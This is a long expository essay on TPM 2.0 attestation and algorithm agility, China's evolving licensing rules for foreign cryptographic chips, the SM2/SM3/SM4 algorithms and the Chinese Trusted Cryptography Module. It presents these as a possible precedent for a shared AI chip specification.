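# TPM 2.0 algorithm agility, China's Trusted Cryptography Module and the prospects for a shared AI chip specification

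## What a Trusted Platform Module does

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip, or equivalent firmware, that stores cryptographic keys, records what software a computer has started, and signs reports of that record for others to check. Most business computers contain one, and Windows 11 requires it. The Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry consortium, writes the specification, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish editions of it as ISO/IEC 11889. China restricted foreign TPMs and developed its own counterpart, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), around Chinese algorithms. TPM 2.0, the current generation, then made the chip's algorithms replaceable, and in 2015 China and the United States both voted to make it an international standard. That vote is a possible precedent for a common specification for governing AI accelerators, the chips used to train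 and run AI models. Its value as a precedent depends on what a TPM does and whom its users have to trust.

The TPM was designed in response to a weakness of antivirus software, which malicious code running with the same privileges can switch off. Attackers had also turned to firmware and bootloaders, which run before the operating system. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) describes the TCG's remedy as a place outside main memory to record the state of software, which could add no more than a dollar to the price of a PC. The resulting chip is passive and acts only in response to commands from the computer's software. Much of the design came from American industry. Microsoft says it contributed the registers and the reporting function to the original TPM and later edited the TPM 2.0 specification.

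Nearly everything the chip does uses hashing, signing or encryption. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, and if the function is secure, nobody can in practice find two inputs that give the same value. The holder of a private key can use it to sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can then check that this private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since. Encryption makes data unreadable to anyone without the right key. Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, while public-key encryption uses a public key to encrypt and the matching private key to decrypt.

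### One start-up, step by step

Suppose a laptop tries to join an office network whose server admits only machines with unaltered software. When the user turns on the laptop, the processor first runs a small piece of firmware that the Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) calls the core root of trust for measurement. The manufacturer should write-protect this firmware, because no earlier code exists to check it. The firmware computes a hash of the next component, sends this hash, called a measurement, to the TPM, and only then runs the component. That component does the same with the bootloader, and the bootloader does the same with the operating system.

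The TPM keeps the measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only ask the TPM to extend one, and the TPM then computes

`PCR_new = H(PCR_old || H(component))`

where H is the hash function and || places two strings end to end. Say that a register starts at zero and the machine runs firmware F and then bootloader B. After F the register holds H(0 || H(F)), and after B it holds H(H(0 || H(F)) || H(B)). A register of 20 bytes, the size in TPM 1.2, can therefore stand for any number of components, and its value depends on their order as well as their content. If an attacker has altered the bootloader, its changed hash enters the register before the altered code runs. The altered code cannot afterwards steer the register back to the expected value, since that would mean finding an input that hashes to an output fixed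 in advance.

To request evidence, the server sends a fresh random number, called a nonce. The laptop's software passes it to the TPM and requests a "quote". The TPM hashes the register values together with the nonce and signs the result. The server then checks the signature, the nonce and the register values. Without the nonce, a compromised laptop could send an old quote saved after a clean start.

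A server rarely has the expected final register value for every legitimate combination of firmware and software, so the laptop also sends a log of the individual measurements. The server applies the formula to the log. If the result matches the signed register value, the log is accurate and the server can assess each entry. This procedure is called attestation, in which a device signs a report about its own identity or state.

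Someone could try to cheat by writing a false report and asking the TPM to sign it as ordinary data. To prevent this, the TPM begins every report it generates with the same four bytes, and it will not use an attestation key, the restricted key that signs quotes, to sign outside data that begins with those bytes.

The Trusted Computing Group explains that, under its approach, a computer may enter any state, including an insecure one, but must report that state accurately, and somebody else decides what to do about it. Attestation therefore does not keep bad software out. A measurement describes a program as it was when it loaded, so an attacker who takes over a running program may leave the registers unchanged. The registers can, however, support enforcement on the machine itself. Microsoft's disk encryption program BitLocker "seals" its key to chosen PCR values, and the TPM releases the key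 only when the registers hold those values.

### The endorsement key and its maker

The signature on a quote proves only that some private key signed it. Anyone can generate a key pair in ordinary software and sign invented register values, so the server needs evidence that the key is inside a real TPM.

That evidence starts with the endorsement key, which the TPM derives from a large random seed and which is in practice unique to the chip. The manufacturer supplies a certificate for it, a signed statement that the public half belongs to a genuine TPM. The endorsement key normally does not sign quotes itself. A permanent, unique identity would let anyone who gathered the reports link all the activity of one machine, and the TCG therefore encourages the use of separate attestation keys. A certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for keys, connects the two as follows:

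1. The laptop sends the authority its endorsement certificate and the public half of a new attestation key.
2. The authority encrypts a challenge in such a way that only the TPM with that endorsement key can recover it, and only if the new attestation key is loaded in the same chip.
3. The laptop returns the recovered challenge, and the authority issues a certificate for the attestation key.

The server can now accept quotes from a TPM that it has never seen. Its trust in a quote depends on the attestation key, then on the endorsement certificate, and finally on a company's root key, the key at the top of the certificate chain. In the worked example in ZPE Systems' *How to validate Endorsement Key certificate*, the issuer is a certificate authority of the German chipmaker Infineon. STMicroelectronics' *ST Trusted Platform Module (TPM) endorsement key (EK) certificates* describes a different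 arrangement, in which an outside authority, GlobalSign, signs the chipmaker's root certificates.

The server has to trust the manufacturer to have generated the seed properly, kept no copy of it, and certified no imitations, and a quote would not reveal a failure on any of these points. The TCG calls a component that must be trusted in this way a root of trust, defined as one that "must always behave in the expected manner because its misbehavior cannot be detected". The older international text, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Trusted Platform Module* (2009), likewise describes each root as working "without external oversight". Both documents cite technical evaluation by competent experts as a source of confidence. Evaluation provides evidence about a design and the samples the experts examined, but the server then has to trust the experts too, and the factory to keep making what they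 examined.

### Algorithms, keys and hidden behaviour

An office that checks its own laptops will usually accept that dependence without much thought, but a government has more reason to hesitate if its ministries use chips from companies under another government's jurisdiction. It may distrust the chips' algorithms or keys, or suspect hidden behaviour, and a remedy for one of these concerns may not address the others.

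A government may object to an algorithm because it suspects that foreign designers know of an unpublished weakness, or because it considers the algorithm too old. TPM 1.2 was open to the second objection because its data structures allowed only RSA for public-key cryptography and SHA-1 for hashing. American law partly explains the choice of RSA alone. Osborn and Challener report that exporters of symmetric encryption chips faced record-keeping duties that computer makers could hardly have met, so the designers left symmetric encryption out, although it would have made the specification much simpler. SHA-1 was designed so that an attacker would need about 2^80 hash computations to find two messages with the same hash. A 2005 attack cut that to 2^69, and in 2013 Osborn and Challener put then-current estimates at around 2^61.5, several hundred thousand times less work than intended. A government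 can have its own mathematicians examine a published algorithm and ask for a different one if they remain unsatisfied. TPM 2.0 can accommodate such a request, which TPM 1.2 could not.

Even if a government trusts a TPM's cryptographic algorithms, a manufacturer that kept copies of the seeds could recompute a chip's private endorsement key and impersonate the chip. It could also certify a software imitation, which would then pass every check that a genuine TPM passes. The manufacturer's home government might order it to do either. A state can respond by issuing certificates from its own certificate authority, which removes the foreign root key from the certificate chain. This does not show that the seed inside a foreign chip is secret, so the state would also want to control how and where the seeds are generated.

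A chip with approved algorithms and domestic certificates may still contain circuits or firmware that depart from the specification. The random number generator is probably the most worrying place, because TPMs create keys from its output. If the maker can predict that output, it can recompute the keys, even though they look ordinary. The specification also lets manufacturers add their own commands, which it advises evaluators to examine, and provides for firmware updates that can change a chip after any inspection. The danger is somewhat limited because a separate TPM chip has no network connection and waits for commands. A hidden function would therefore have to work through weak keys or with the help of other software on the computer. Rewriting a specification does little to resolve this kind of distrust. A state needs to inspect the design and production, or buy from a supplier it controls.

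A foreign factory can build a chip around Chinese algorithms, but Beijing would still have the same doubts about its seeds and circuits. Those doubts would not apply to a chip that a Chinese factory built around RSA and SHA-1, though it would lack the algorithms Beijing prefers.

### SM2, SM3 and SM4

The Chinese algorithms are SM2, SM3 and SM4. SM stands for *ShangMi*, "commercial cryptography", and the standards come from China's Office of State Commercial Cryptography Administration (OSCCA), which also licenses cryptographic products. *ShangMi (SM) Cipher Suites for TLS 1.3* (Yang, 2021), a guide to using the algorithms for secure internet connections, describes them as "becoming mandatory in China".

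SM2 is a family of public-key methods for signatures, encryption and key exchange. It uses an elliptic curve, a type of equation whose points allow much shorter keys than RSA for similar strength. SM2 requires one specific curve, defined over a 256-bit prime field, whereas its closest Western counterpart, the signature algorithm ECDSA, works with a choice of curves. SM3 is a hash function with a 256-bit output, and SM4 is a symmetric block cipher with a 128-bit key.

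| Algorithm | Function | Size | Nearest Western counterpart | Publication in China | Entry into ISO/IEC cryptography standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SM2 | Signatures, public-key encryption, key exchange | 256-bit field | ECDSA and ECDH on the P-256 curve | Industry standard GM/T 0003, 2012 | ISO/IEC 14888-3, 2018 (signatures) |
| SM3 | Hashing | 256-bit output | SHA-256 | December 2010; GM/T 0004, 2012 | ISO/IEC 10118-3, 2018 |
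| SM4 | Block encryption | 128-bit key | AES with a 128-bit key | 2003 and 2006; GM/T 0002, 2012 | Amendment to ISO/IEC 18033-3, 2021 |

SM4 is the oldest of them. Lu Shuwang invented it under the name SMS4. It first appeared in 2003 in a Chinese standard for wireless networks, according to *draft-crypto-sm4*, an English description for internet engineers. OSCCA published it separately in 2006 and renamed it later. Publication mattered for the TPM because the TCG could not include algorithms that China kept secret.

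The evidence here on the strength of the three algorithms is limited. Yang, who works at the Chinese company Ant Group, wrote in 2021 that no security issues had been found in any of them. Wikipedia's *SM3 (hash function)* attributes the claim that SM3 resembles SHA-256 in security and efficiency to the China Internet Network Information Center, which is not a disinterested source. Neither statement is an independent analysis, though foreign cryptographers can carry one out because the algorithms are published.

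International recognition of the Chinese algorithms came slowly. SM3 entered the ISO/IEC standard for hash functions in 2018. SM2 signatures were due to be added through an amendment to the 2016 edition of the signature standard, but the project record for ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Digital signatures with appendix* shows that the amendment was deleted in November 2018 and replaced by a new edition that covers SM2. SM4 took longer. The cover of the draft amendment from ISO/IEC (2020) lists a ballot from 30 November 2020 to 22 February 2021, and the amendment was published that June. The catalogue entry for INCITS's *Information Technology* (2022) shows that INCITS, an American standards body, adopted the amendment unchanged as a national standard, though this does not require anyone in the United States to use SM4.

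ISO and IEC had not yet accepted any of the three algorithms into their general cryptography standards when they published *Information technology — Trusted platform module library* (2015), the edition for which China and the United States both voted. Even in 2019, the Trusted Computing Group listed the Chinese GM/T documents themselves among the references an implementer needs.

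## China's licensing rules for foreign cryptographic chips

For about a decade, Chinese law left foreign chipmakers with almost no way to sell a TPM in China as a standalone product. Algorithms were part of the difficulty, but the licensing rules also covered who made, sold and used cryptographic products. China has rewritten these rules several times since 1999, so a description that was accurate in 2010 may be wrong today.

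The regulator was called the State Encryption Management Commission in 1999 and later became the State Cryptography Administration, which runs OSCCA. Many writers use the last two names interchangeably.

### The 1999 regulation and the "core function" notice

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued its regulation on commercial cryptography as Order No. 273 in October 1999. "Commercial" cryptography protects information that is not a state secret. The regulation nevertheless treated the technology itself as a state secret (Conventus Law, 2019), and so placed its research, production, sale and use under special control.

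*People's Republic of China*, part of a survey of national encryption laws by Koops (2013), lists the main duties. Only designated manufacturers could make cryptographic products, and they needed approval for each type and model, including its key length. Nobody could distribute products made abroad. Users had to use approved products, not foreign ones or ones they had developed themselves, though embassies and consulates were exempt. The State Cryptography Administration's guide for testing laboratories, *商用密码产品质量检测机构资质认定服务指南*, quotes Article 9, which also required every product to pass tests at a body chosen by the regulator.

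Read literally, these rules would have kept most modern computers out of China, because operating systems and web browsers contain encryption. Forney (2000), in *China Reverses Harsh Internet Rules, Easing Threat to Trade*, reported that strict enforcement would have stopped Microsoft from selling Windows 2000, which was due to go on sale there that month. Cisco would have had to redesign network equipment so that Chinese companies could supply the encryption.

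The commission relaxed its rules in a four-point circular in March 2000. Only a specialised type of encryption product, which it called a "black box", had to be of Chinese design, and mobile phones, Windows and browsers were exempt. The circular also ruled out key escrow, in which users deposit their keys with a third party that could hand them to the government. American companies had lobbied for the change, and the circular mentioned World Trade Organization rules and promises to foreign governments.

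Norton Rose Fulbright's *China passes new cryptography law* summarises the circular as a "core function" test, which limits the rules to hardware and software whose core functions are encryption and decryption. Koops was less confident and thought the exemption seemed to cover only products from before 2000. The law firm still relied on the circular almost twenty years later, which counts against his narrower reading.

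The test is easy to apply to a laptop, which is a general-purpose machine with some cryptography built in, but much harder to apply to the TPM on the laptop's circuit board. A manufacturer could argue that the chip's purpose is to record and report the state of software, and that encryption only serves this purpose. But the chip's functions are almost all cryptographic, and a regulator considering it separately from the computer could reasonably call it a cryptographic product.

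### The 2007 change

OSCCA reportedly took that second view in 2007. The source is a database of trade restrictions from ECIPE, a trade policy think tank in Brussels. According to its entry, OSCCA began in that year to consider TPMs and smart cards as core encryption products, and foreign or foreign-invested companies could then no longer make or sell them. (A foreign-invested company is one set up in China with foreign shareholders.)

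The entry cites no OSCCA document. The regulator issued two rules on 24 March 2007, both listed in a repeal order from the State Cryptography Administration (2017). One title concerns the use of cryptographic products in general and the other their use by foreigners in China, and neither suggests a new classification of chips. The change may have been made in administrative practice, without a published rule.

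There is better evidence that the classification existed by 2015. In November of that year, Li and Liu (2015), two employees of the independent testing laboratory atsec China, presented *Introduction to the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* at a conference in Washington. They listed TPM chips, smart card chips and USB tokens among the products with a cryptographic core function that needed an OSCCA certificate, and said that no foreign encryption product could lawfully be sold or used in China. They did not speak for the government, but they worked with its certification rules and said that all their information was public. Their slides support ECIPE's claim about the classification, but not the year ECIPE gives for it.

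Once OSCCA had classified the TPM in this way, the existing licensing system was enough to exclude foreign suppliers. Covington's *China Revises Rules on Commercial Encryption Products* (2017) describes separate approvals for the manufacturer, the distributor and the product, and reports that no foreign-invested company had ever obtained a manufacturer or distributor approval. ECIPE also reports that only Chinese or Chinese-owned companies were eligible in practice.

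A Chinese manufacturer could expect certification to take about six months. Li and Liu explain that the manufacturer had to be able to design the product and have a factory to make it in. OSCCA checked a chip's design against its criteria for security chips and ran 15 tests on its random numbers. The chip had to implement the Chinese algorithms, but it could apparently offer international ones as well. A panel of eight to ten experts, at least half of them from outside OSCCA, then examined the product on site. By October 2015, OSCCA's list held 1,322 certified items.

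OSCCA's checks could hardly show that a manufacturer had kept no copies of the keys, so the restriction to Chinese-owned suppliers mattered more against that risk.

Covington notes an exception for foreign companies and individuals in China, who could apply to use a foreign-made product if they had a legitimate business need and its use would not harm national security. For hardware, they needed both a use permit and an import permit. A multinational's Shanghai office could therefore apply to use foreign cryptographic hardware under this exception, but a Chinese company could not.

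### TPMs in processor firmware

Li and Liu also state in their slides that "software or firmware products are not affected". A processor manufacturer can provide a TPM's functions in firmware that runs in a protected part of the main processor. If Li and Liu are right, a firmware TPM needed no OSCCA certificate, although a separate chip with the same commands and algorithms did.

That is a strange result for a security rule. The foreign company that supplies a firmware TPM also supplies the processor the whole computer depends on, so Beijing would have at least as much reason to worry about hidden behaviour.

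The exemption was probably narrower than the slide suggests. The notice of 2000 covered software as well as hardware if encryption was its core function, and Covington describes a permit that foreign companies needed until 2017 to use foreign encryption software. The core function test provided a stronger argument for exempting a firmware TPM, because the TPM is one built-in feature of a processor and a processor's core function is general computation. By that argument, the TPM would not need certification even if firmware as such had no exemption.

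Li and Liu also report that OSCCA would not certify an ordinary chip that ran the Chinese algorithms in software. So although a firmware TPM could enter China inside an ordinary computer without meeting the requirement, it was not an option for customers who had to buy certified cryptography. In 2015 these customers already included banks and other important industries, which had to choose certified products when buying new payment terminals, key-storage machines and similar equipment.

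### From licensing companies to certifying products

On 29 September 2017 the State Council abolished the approvals for manufacturers and distributors, along with the use permits for foreigners. That December the State Cryptography Administration repealed its 2005 rules on sales and both 2007 rules. It still approved each type and model of product, and products still had to use algorithms that it recognised. A manufacturer now had to be an independent legal entity with suitable staff, premises and quality control, and a foreign-owned subsidiary could meet these conditions on paper.

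China also kept an import permit requirement for certain hardware. The catalogue that Covington reproduces has nine entries, covering encrypted fax machines, telephones, routers and network switches, as well as cipher machines and cipher cards. It does not list security chips.

The Cryptography Law took effect on 1 January 2020. China Daily's English text, *Cryptography Law of the People's Republic of China* (2019), divides cryptography into three classes. "Core" and "common" cryptography protect state secrets and are themselves state secrets. Commercial cryptography protects other information, and the law no longer treats it as secret. Companies must follow mandatory national standards, but under Article 24 the state only "encourages" them to adopt voluntary ones.

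Certification became voluntary for most commercial products. Steptoe's *The New Chinese Encryption Regime* explains that it is compulsory for products that affect national security, the economy or the public interest and appear in a government catalogue of critical network equipment and network security products. The law also prohibits the regulator from demanding source code during supervision, which foreign suppliers had long feared it would do.

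A separate list, *商用密码产品认证目录（第一批）* (May 2020), sets out 22 types of product that can be certified and the standards for each. One type is the trusted computing platform, chiefly in the form of China's own TCM. Another is the security chip, defined broadly enough to include a TPM. A third covers other cryptographic modules in hardware, software or firmware, so a firmware TPM may now have a route to certification that Li and Liu did not see in 2015.

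All these products must use algorithms that meet national requirements, and the list names SM2, SM3 and SM4 among them. A TPM that offers only RSA and SHA-256 would not meet them. A foreign TPM with the Chinese algorithms could at least apply, since the list sets no condition on the manufacturer's nationality.

### The trade lists and the rules since 2023

New import and export lists took effect on 1 January 2021. KPMG's *New Year Brings New Chinese Trade Controls on Cryptography* (2021) summarises them in English. Importers need a licence for encrypted telephones and fax machines, and for certain cipher machines, cipher cards and devices for virtual private networks. Security chips are on the export list only.

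Even there, the definition leaves out most TPMs. It covers only chips that exceed a minimum key length of 64 bits for symmetric encryption, 768 bits for RSA or 128 bits for elliptic curves, which any current TPM does. The chip must also be either dedicated to a field such as electric power, taxation, public security or finance, or capable of more than 10 gigabits per second of symmetric encryption or more than 50,000 signatures per second. A TPM in an office computer is a general-purpose component and is far slower than this.

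The speed limits also mean that a plug-in TPM would not need a licence even if a customs officer regarded it as a cipher card, which is on the import list. KPMG explains that the controls on cipher cards generally apply only above the same speeds.

The State Council's revised regulation on commercial cryptography, *商用密码管理条例* (2023), replaced the 1999 regulation and took effect on 1 July 2023. The European Chamber had asked OSCCA to release the revision "speedily" nine years earlier, according to its notes from the *Information Security Working Group Meeting with OSCCA* (2014).

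The new text requires an import licence for commercial cryptography that has an encryption function and could affect national security or the public interest. Cryptography in everyday goods is exempt, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Regulations on the Administration of Commercial Encryption including import licensing requirements*. This is close to the core function test of 2000, except that importers can now check a published list to see which products need a licence.

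Some users face stricter duties. Fu, Zhou and Tan, three lawyers writing for companies that want to use foreign cryptography in China, explain that operators of critical information infrastructure must have their cryptography assessed and use products that have passed testing and certification. Similar duties apply to networks at level three or above in China's multi-level protection scheme, which grades information systems from one to five by sensitivity. The lawyers warn that foreign products may fail because their algorithms do not meet Chinese standards.

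The State Cryptography Administration, the internet authority and the police ministry added rules for critical infrastructure in June 2025. The *关键信息基础设施商用密码使用管理规定* (2025), in force since 1 August 2025, requires the authority in charge of each sector to plan how its operators will use commercial cryptography and to report to the central government by 31 March each year. The rules cover how operators use cryptography and do not bring back a general licence for manufacturers or importers.

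Whether a TPM needs a licence therefore depends on what someone wants to do with it:

| Activity | Position under the rules in force from August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Importing an ordinary TPM, or a computer that contains one | No cryptography import licence, because the import list omits security chips |
| Making or selling TPMs in China | No company licence since 2017; certification is voluntary unless the compulsory catalogue covers the product |
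| Exporting TPMs from China | Licence only for chips dedicated to listed fields or above the speed limits |
| Using a TPM in an ordinary office | No permit |
| Relying on a TPM in critical infrastructure or a level-three network | Certified product needed, which in practice means one with Chinese algorithms |

The last row is the least certain. An assessor might ignore a foreign TPM that is in a server but plays no part in protecting the system. Leaving it out of the assessment is much harder if the operator uses it for attestation or to protect disk encryption keys.

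### Did China ban the TPM?

The common claim that China "banned the TPM" has some basis. The 1999 regulation prohibited the distribution of foreign encryption products, and Li and Liu, who knew the system well, described this prohibition as still in force in 2015. If ECIPE is right about 2007, the prohibition covered TPM chips from then on.

But the restriction depended on where a product came from and whether OSCCA had approved it, and none of the legal texts described above prohibits the TPM by name. A Chinese company could seek approval for a security chip that did the same job as a TPM, and a foreign company in China could apply to use a foreign chip. The restriction probably didn't cover TPMs in firmware.

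Enforcement may also have been looser than the law. Smart card chips were in the same category as TPM chips, so the law, read strictly, would have required every bank card in China to contain a certified chip. Yet Li and Liu report that in 2015 certified chips were only "recommended" for new cards. More than ten banks were still testing them internally, and one large commercial bank had issued only 20,000 cards with them. Enforcement may have been similarly loose for TPM chips, though the bank card example doesn't prove it.

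From about 2007 until the reforms of 2017, China did not let foreign companies make or sell separate TPM chips there without approvals that none of them could obtain. Since then, foreign suppliers have mainly faced an algorithm and certification requirement in sensitive systems. "Ban" is a fair, if loose, description of how the earlier rules affected those suppliers, but it is wrong for the current rules.

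### Security or protectionism

Chinese authorities justify the rules on security grounds. People's Daily's commentary on the 2023 revision, *深入贯彻落实《商用密码管理条例》 奋力开创新时代商用密码工作新局面* (2023), lists the security of networks and information, national security and the public interest among the revision's aims. This fits with Forney's 2000 report that officials at the encryption commission acknowledged working with the Ministry of State Security, China's spy service.

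There is also a serious technical argument for the policy. A TPM's reports would not reveal that its keys had been copied or its random numbers weakened, so China has reason to care who owns the manufacturer as well as how the chip is designed. The argument does not depend on proven sabotage, and the official texts described here contain no example of a compromised foreign TPM.

Foreign industry has argued that the rules went far beyond what security required. The European Chamber's *Information Security Position Paper 2015/2016*, which represented smart card and semiconductor companies, complained that China applied one concept of encryption to both commercial products and state security. DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for technology companies, objected to the draft revised regulation, arguing that most governments do not regulate the import or domestic use of cryptography. In a 2019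 submission, DIGITALEUROPE and ESIA, the semiconductor industry's association, had asked for a complete exemption for products in which encryption is a subsidiary feature.

These organisations represent companies that lost sales, so their view of China's motives calls for some caution. The exclusion is better established, because Covington and ECIPE both describe it. It also reached well beyond the TPM. ECIPE reports that the rules shut international companies out of government contracts for smart cards, firewalls and secure databases. The multi-level protection scheme separately required systems at level three and above to use products from Chinese companies, with Chinese intellectual property in their key components. Hospitals and educational institutions were among the buyers that wrote these conditions into their tenders.

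OSCCA's role is perhaps the best evidence for the charge of protectionism. Li and Liu list three tasks for it: testing products, issuing certificates, and acting as "market developer and supervisor". In the third, it developed new markets for certified products and monitored their sales, which manufacturers had to report every year. OSCCA therefore had a commercial interest in the success of the products it approved, and no outside laboratory could evaluate them in its place.

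Security and industrial policy probably both shaped the old system. Concern about foreign control can explain why a ministry would refuse a foreign TPM, but it is a weaker reason to keep foreign-owned companies out of the transport card market. The reforms of 2017 and 2020 removed many of the restrictions on foreign-owned companies in commercial markets but kept the tighter rules for sensitive systems, which suggests that the government did not consider all the earlier barriers essential to security.

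Before the 2017 reforms, a foreign manufacturer could add SM2, SM3 and SM4 to a TPM and still be excluded because of its ownership. Afterwards, it could meet the requirement by supporting these published algorithms, although a Chinese buyer who distrusted the company could still refuse the chip.

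## The Trusted Cryptography Module

Chinese computer makers could fit the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM) in machines sold in China while the licensing rules kept foreign TPM chips out. The 2012 version closely followed the older TPM 1.2, but used different cryptography and added one key. Who creates that key affects how far the chip can be trusted. Later versions were much closer to TPM 2.0.

### From the Hengzhi chip to published standards

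Lenovo was selling PCs with a Chinese-designed security chip, the Hengzhi, before China published a specification for the TCM. The Hengzhi was a microcontroller that stored secrets and apparently offered functions similar to a TPM's, though it did not follow the TCG's specifications. As late as September 2006, nobody had published a specification for it, so outsiders had no good way to check how similar it was. Lenovo bought IBM's PC business in 2005, so the Hengzhi may have grown out of IBM's Embedded Security Subsystem, a smart card chip fixed to the motherboard, but this is conjecture.

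Other manufacturers could not build to an unpublished design. In 2007 the State Cryptography Administration issued a specification for a "cryptographic support platform for trusted computing", whose hardware part is the TCM. According to ECIPE, OSCCA began to exclude foreign TPMs the same year. The regulator may have wanted a domestic chip to replace them, but the timing does not prove it.

The Administration turned this work into three industry standards in 2012. All three have the main title *Trusted computing*, so they are easier to tell apart by number. GM/T 0011 (2012) describes how the platform works and which functions it offers to applications. GM/T 0012 defines the commands that software sends to the chip, and GM/T 0013 (2012) explains how to test whether a chip carries them out correctly. A national standard with the same subtitle as GM/T 0011 followed in 2013.

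The foreword to the 2012 edition of GM/T 0011 lists 13 drafting organisations, all of them Chinese. Legend Holdings, Lenovo's parent company, comes first. The list also includes the computer makers Tongfang, Founder and Great Wall, the Institute of Software at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and the army's National University of Defense Technology. Nationz and Beijing Zhaori, also listed, designed security chips and probably supplied some of the first TCMs. The companies that would build and buy the chip therefore helped write its specification, much as American industry had done for the TPM. The military university's involvement suggests that the state's interest went beyond licensing.

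*Research on Trusted Computing Technology* (2011), a survey in a Chinese computing journal, says that the TCM and China's own algorithms gave the country an independent set of standards and a complete industry, and broke a monopoly. The claim of independence is fair for the algorithms but not for the commands.

### The TCM beside TPM 1.2

Both designs divide the work between a chip and supporting software. The TCM holds the protected keys and the PCRs, while software called the "TCM service module" runs on the main processor and lets applications use the chip without handling the details of its commands. The 2012 standards define the TCM itself as hardware, so firmware versions like those that processor manufacturers offer for the TPM would not qualify.

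| Feature | TPM 1.2 | TCM, 2012 standards |
|---|---|---|
| Public-key algorithm | RSA | SM2 |
| Hash function | SHA-1, 20-byte output | SM3, 32-byte output |
| Symmetric encryption | Optional, with no command for encrypting a user's data | SM4, with commands to encrypt and decrypt |
| Key that protects other stored keys | Storage root key | Storage master key |
| Authorisation sessions | Three protocols: OIAP, OSAP and DSAP | One protocol, opened with `TCM_APCreate` |
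| Certified platform keys | Attestation identity key | Platform identity key and platform encryption key |
| Example of a hash command | `TPM_SHA1Start` | `TCM_SM3Start` |

SM3's longer output makes each PCR 32 bytes long. Unlike TPM 1.2, the TCM also encrypts data directly for outside software, using SM4. wolfSSL's *Differences Between TPM 1.2 and TPM 2.0*, a software vendor's summary, lists AES as optional in TPM 1.2. TPM 1.2 also has nothing comparable to GM/T 0011's functions for key negotiation, in which two parties agree on a shared secret over an open connection.

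The key hierarchies are much more alike. Both chips have an endorsement key, and both set up a storage key when an owner takes control. The storage key protects the keys that the owner creates later, so software can keep those keys encrypted on an ordinary disk and load them into the chip when it needs them. GM/T 0011 and TPM 1.2 both allow two kinds of endorsement key, one that the user can revoke and one that nobody can.

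The Chinese designers simplified authorisation. Under TPM 1.2, an application that needs a password-protected signing key opens a session and receives a fresh random number from the chip. It then uses a secret derived from the password to compute an HMAC, a hash that depends on a secret, over the command and the session's random numbers. The chip repeats the calculation and rejects the command if the two results differ. The secret never passes over the wires between the processor and the chip, and an eavesdropper cannot reuse an old authorisation. In his lecture slides on the TPM, Pohlmann describes a dedicated HMAC engine that exists mainly to serve these protocols.

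TPM 1.2 uses three kinds of authorization session. An OIAP session works with any object, as long as the caller knows the secret for each one. An OSAP session is tied to a single object and produces a temporary secret, which the caller needs to set a new key's password safely. A DSAP session lets the owner delegate some rights to someone else. The TCM has a single protocol, in which software opens a session with `TCM_APCreate` and closes it with `TCM_APTerminate`. Its HMACs use SM3. GM/T 0013 lists no commands for delegation, so the simpler design apparently leaves that feature out.

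The remaining commands largely follow TPM 1.2. GM/T 0013 covers 63 of them, and about 50 have the same names as TPM 1.2 commands in ISO/IEC's 2009 edition, apart from the first three letters. `TPM_TakeOwnership` becomes `TCM_TakeOwnership`, and the commands for sealing data, extending a PCR and signing a quote also keep their names. Another four are the old SHA-1 commands with SM3 instead. The rest are mainly the authorisation protocol, the SM2 and SM4 operations and two commands for the platform encryption key.

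The chips are not interchangeable, despite the matching names. A program written for TPM 1.2 opens an OIAP or OSAP session before using a protected key and relies on 20-byte hashes, so it would fail on a TCM almost immediately. Software companies had to support the TCM separately, even though its design would have been familiar to anyone who had worked with a TPM.

### What the compliance tests can find

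GM/T 0013 uses two test methods. For a command that works on its own, the tester sends a fixed input and checks the output against a "test vector", a worked example with known values. For functions that need several commands in the right order, or that depend on a manufacturer's own choices, the tester runs a script, which either the manufacturer or the assessor can write. The standard maps which commands depend on which others, because a script that calls them in the wrong order would fail even on a good chip.

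A manufacturer may build a test mode into its chips. In this mode a chip must be able to prove that it is being tested, for example by reporting an unusual version number or using a fixed endorsement key. The standard makes manufacturers and system suppliers responsible for keeping chips that offer only this mode out of products. If a product used a chip with the fixed key, anyone who knew the private half of that key could impersonate the chip and every other chip that contained it.

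GM/T 0013 does not cover security. According to its first page, compliance tests cannot replace a security check, which other specifications cover. A chip with a hidden weakness could therefore pass every test. All five organisations that drafted the tests had also drafted GM/T 0011, so they had the expertise, but nobody outside the group that drafted GM/T 0011 had a formal part in deciding what to test.

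### The platform encryption key

In TPM 1.2, the attestation identity key signs quotes, and a certificate authority certifies the key. The TCM's equivalent is the platform identity key, which the command `TCM_MakeIdentity` generates in the chip and an authority also certifies.

The TCM adds a platform encryption key with its own certificate. *The Strategy of TC 3.0*, a Chinese account of the country's trusted computing programme, lists this "double-certificate structure" among its achievements. An ordinary reason to separate encryption and signing keys is that a company may want a spare copy of a decryption key, so that it can still read its files if a computer breaks. A spare copy of a signing key has no such use, and whoever held it could sign in the computer's name.

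The two keys reach the chip in different ways. GM/T 0011 lists functions to create a request for the platform encryption key, obtain its certificate and import the key. It lists no import function for the platform identity key. The import step almost certainly brings in the private half of the encryption key, because the certificate already contains the public half and software can use a public key without the chip. So something outside the TCM generates the pair.

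An authority probably generates the keys that come from outside the chip. Under the two-certificate system common in China, users generate their own signing keys, while a key management centre attached to the certificate authority generates their encryption keys. The centre sends each user the private key in encrypted form and keeps a copy for recovery. The three functions in GM/T 0011 fit this procedure well. They would also fit a company server that generated keys for its own machines and then deleted them, since the functions' names do not identify who generates the key or what happens to it afterwards. Generation outside the chip is well supported, but the evidence does not establish that anyone keeps a copy.

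The 2023 edition of GM/T 0011 does not settle the question. It gives the origin of most keys. The manufacturer generates the endorsement key, the TCM generates the storage master key and the platform identity key, and user keys may come from inside or outside the TCM. The list omits the platform encryption key, but the same chapter explains how to load its private half into the chip and how to destroy it. The drafters may have intended to remove the key and overlooked these passages, or they may have left its origin to other rules on certificates.

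If an authority kept a copy, it could decrypt anything that others had encrypted for that platform key. It could not undermine attestation by forging the computer's quotes, because the platform identity key that signs them is generated inside the chip. Users could limit the loss of secrecy by encrypting important data with a user key generated in the TCM. But keeping a copy would be hard to reconcile with the circular of 2000, in which the regulator ruled out key escrow.

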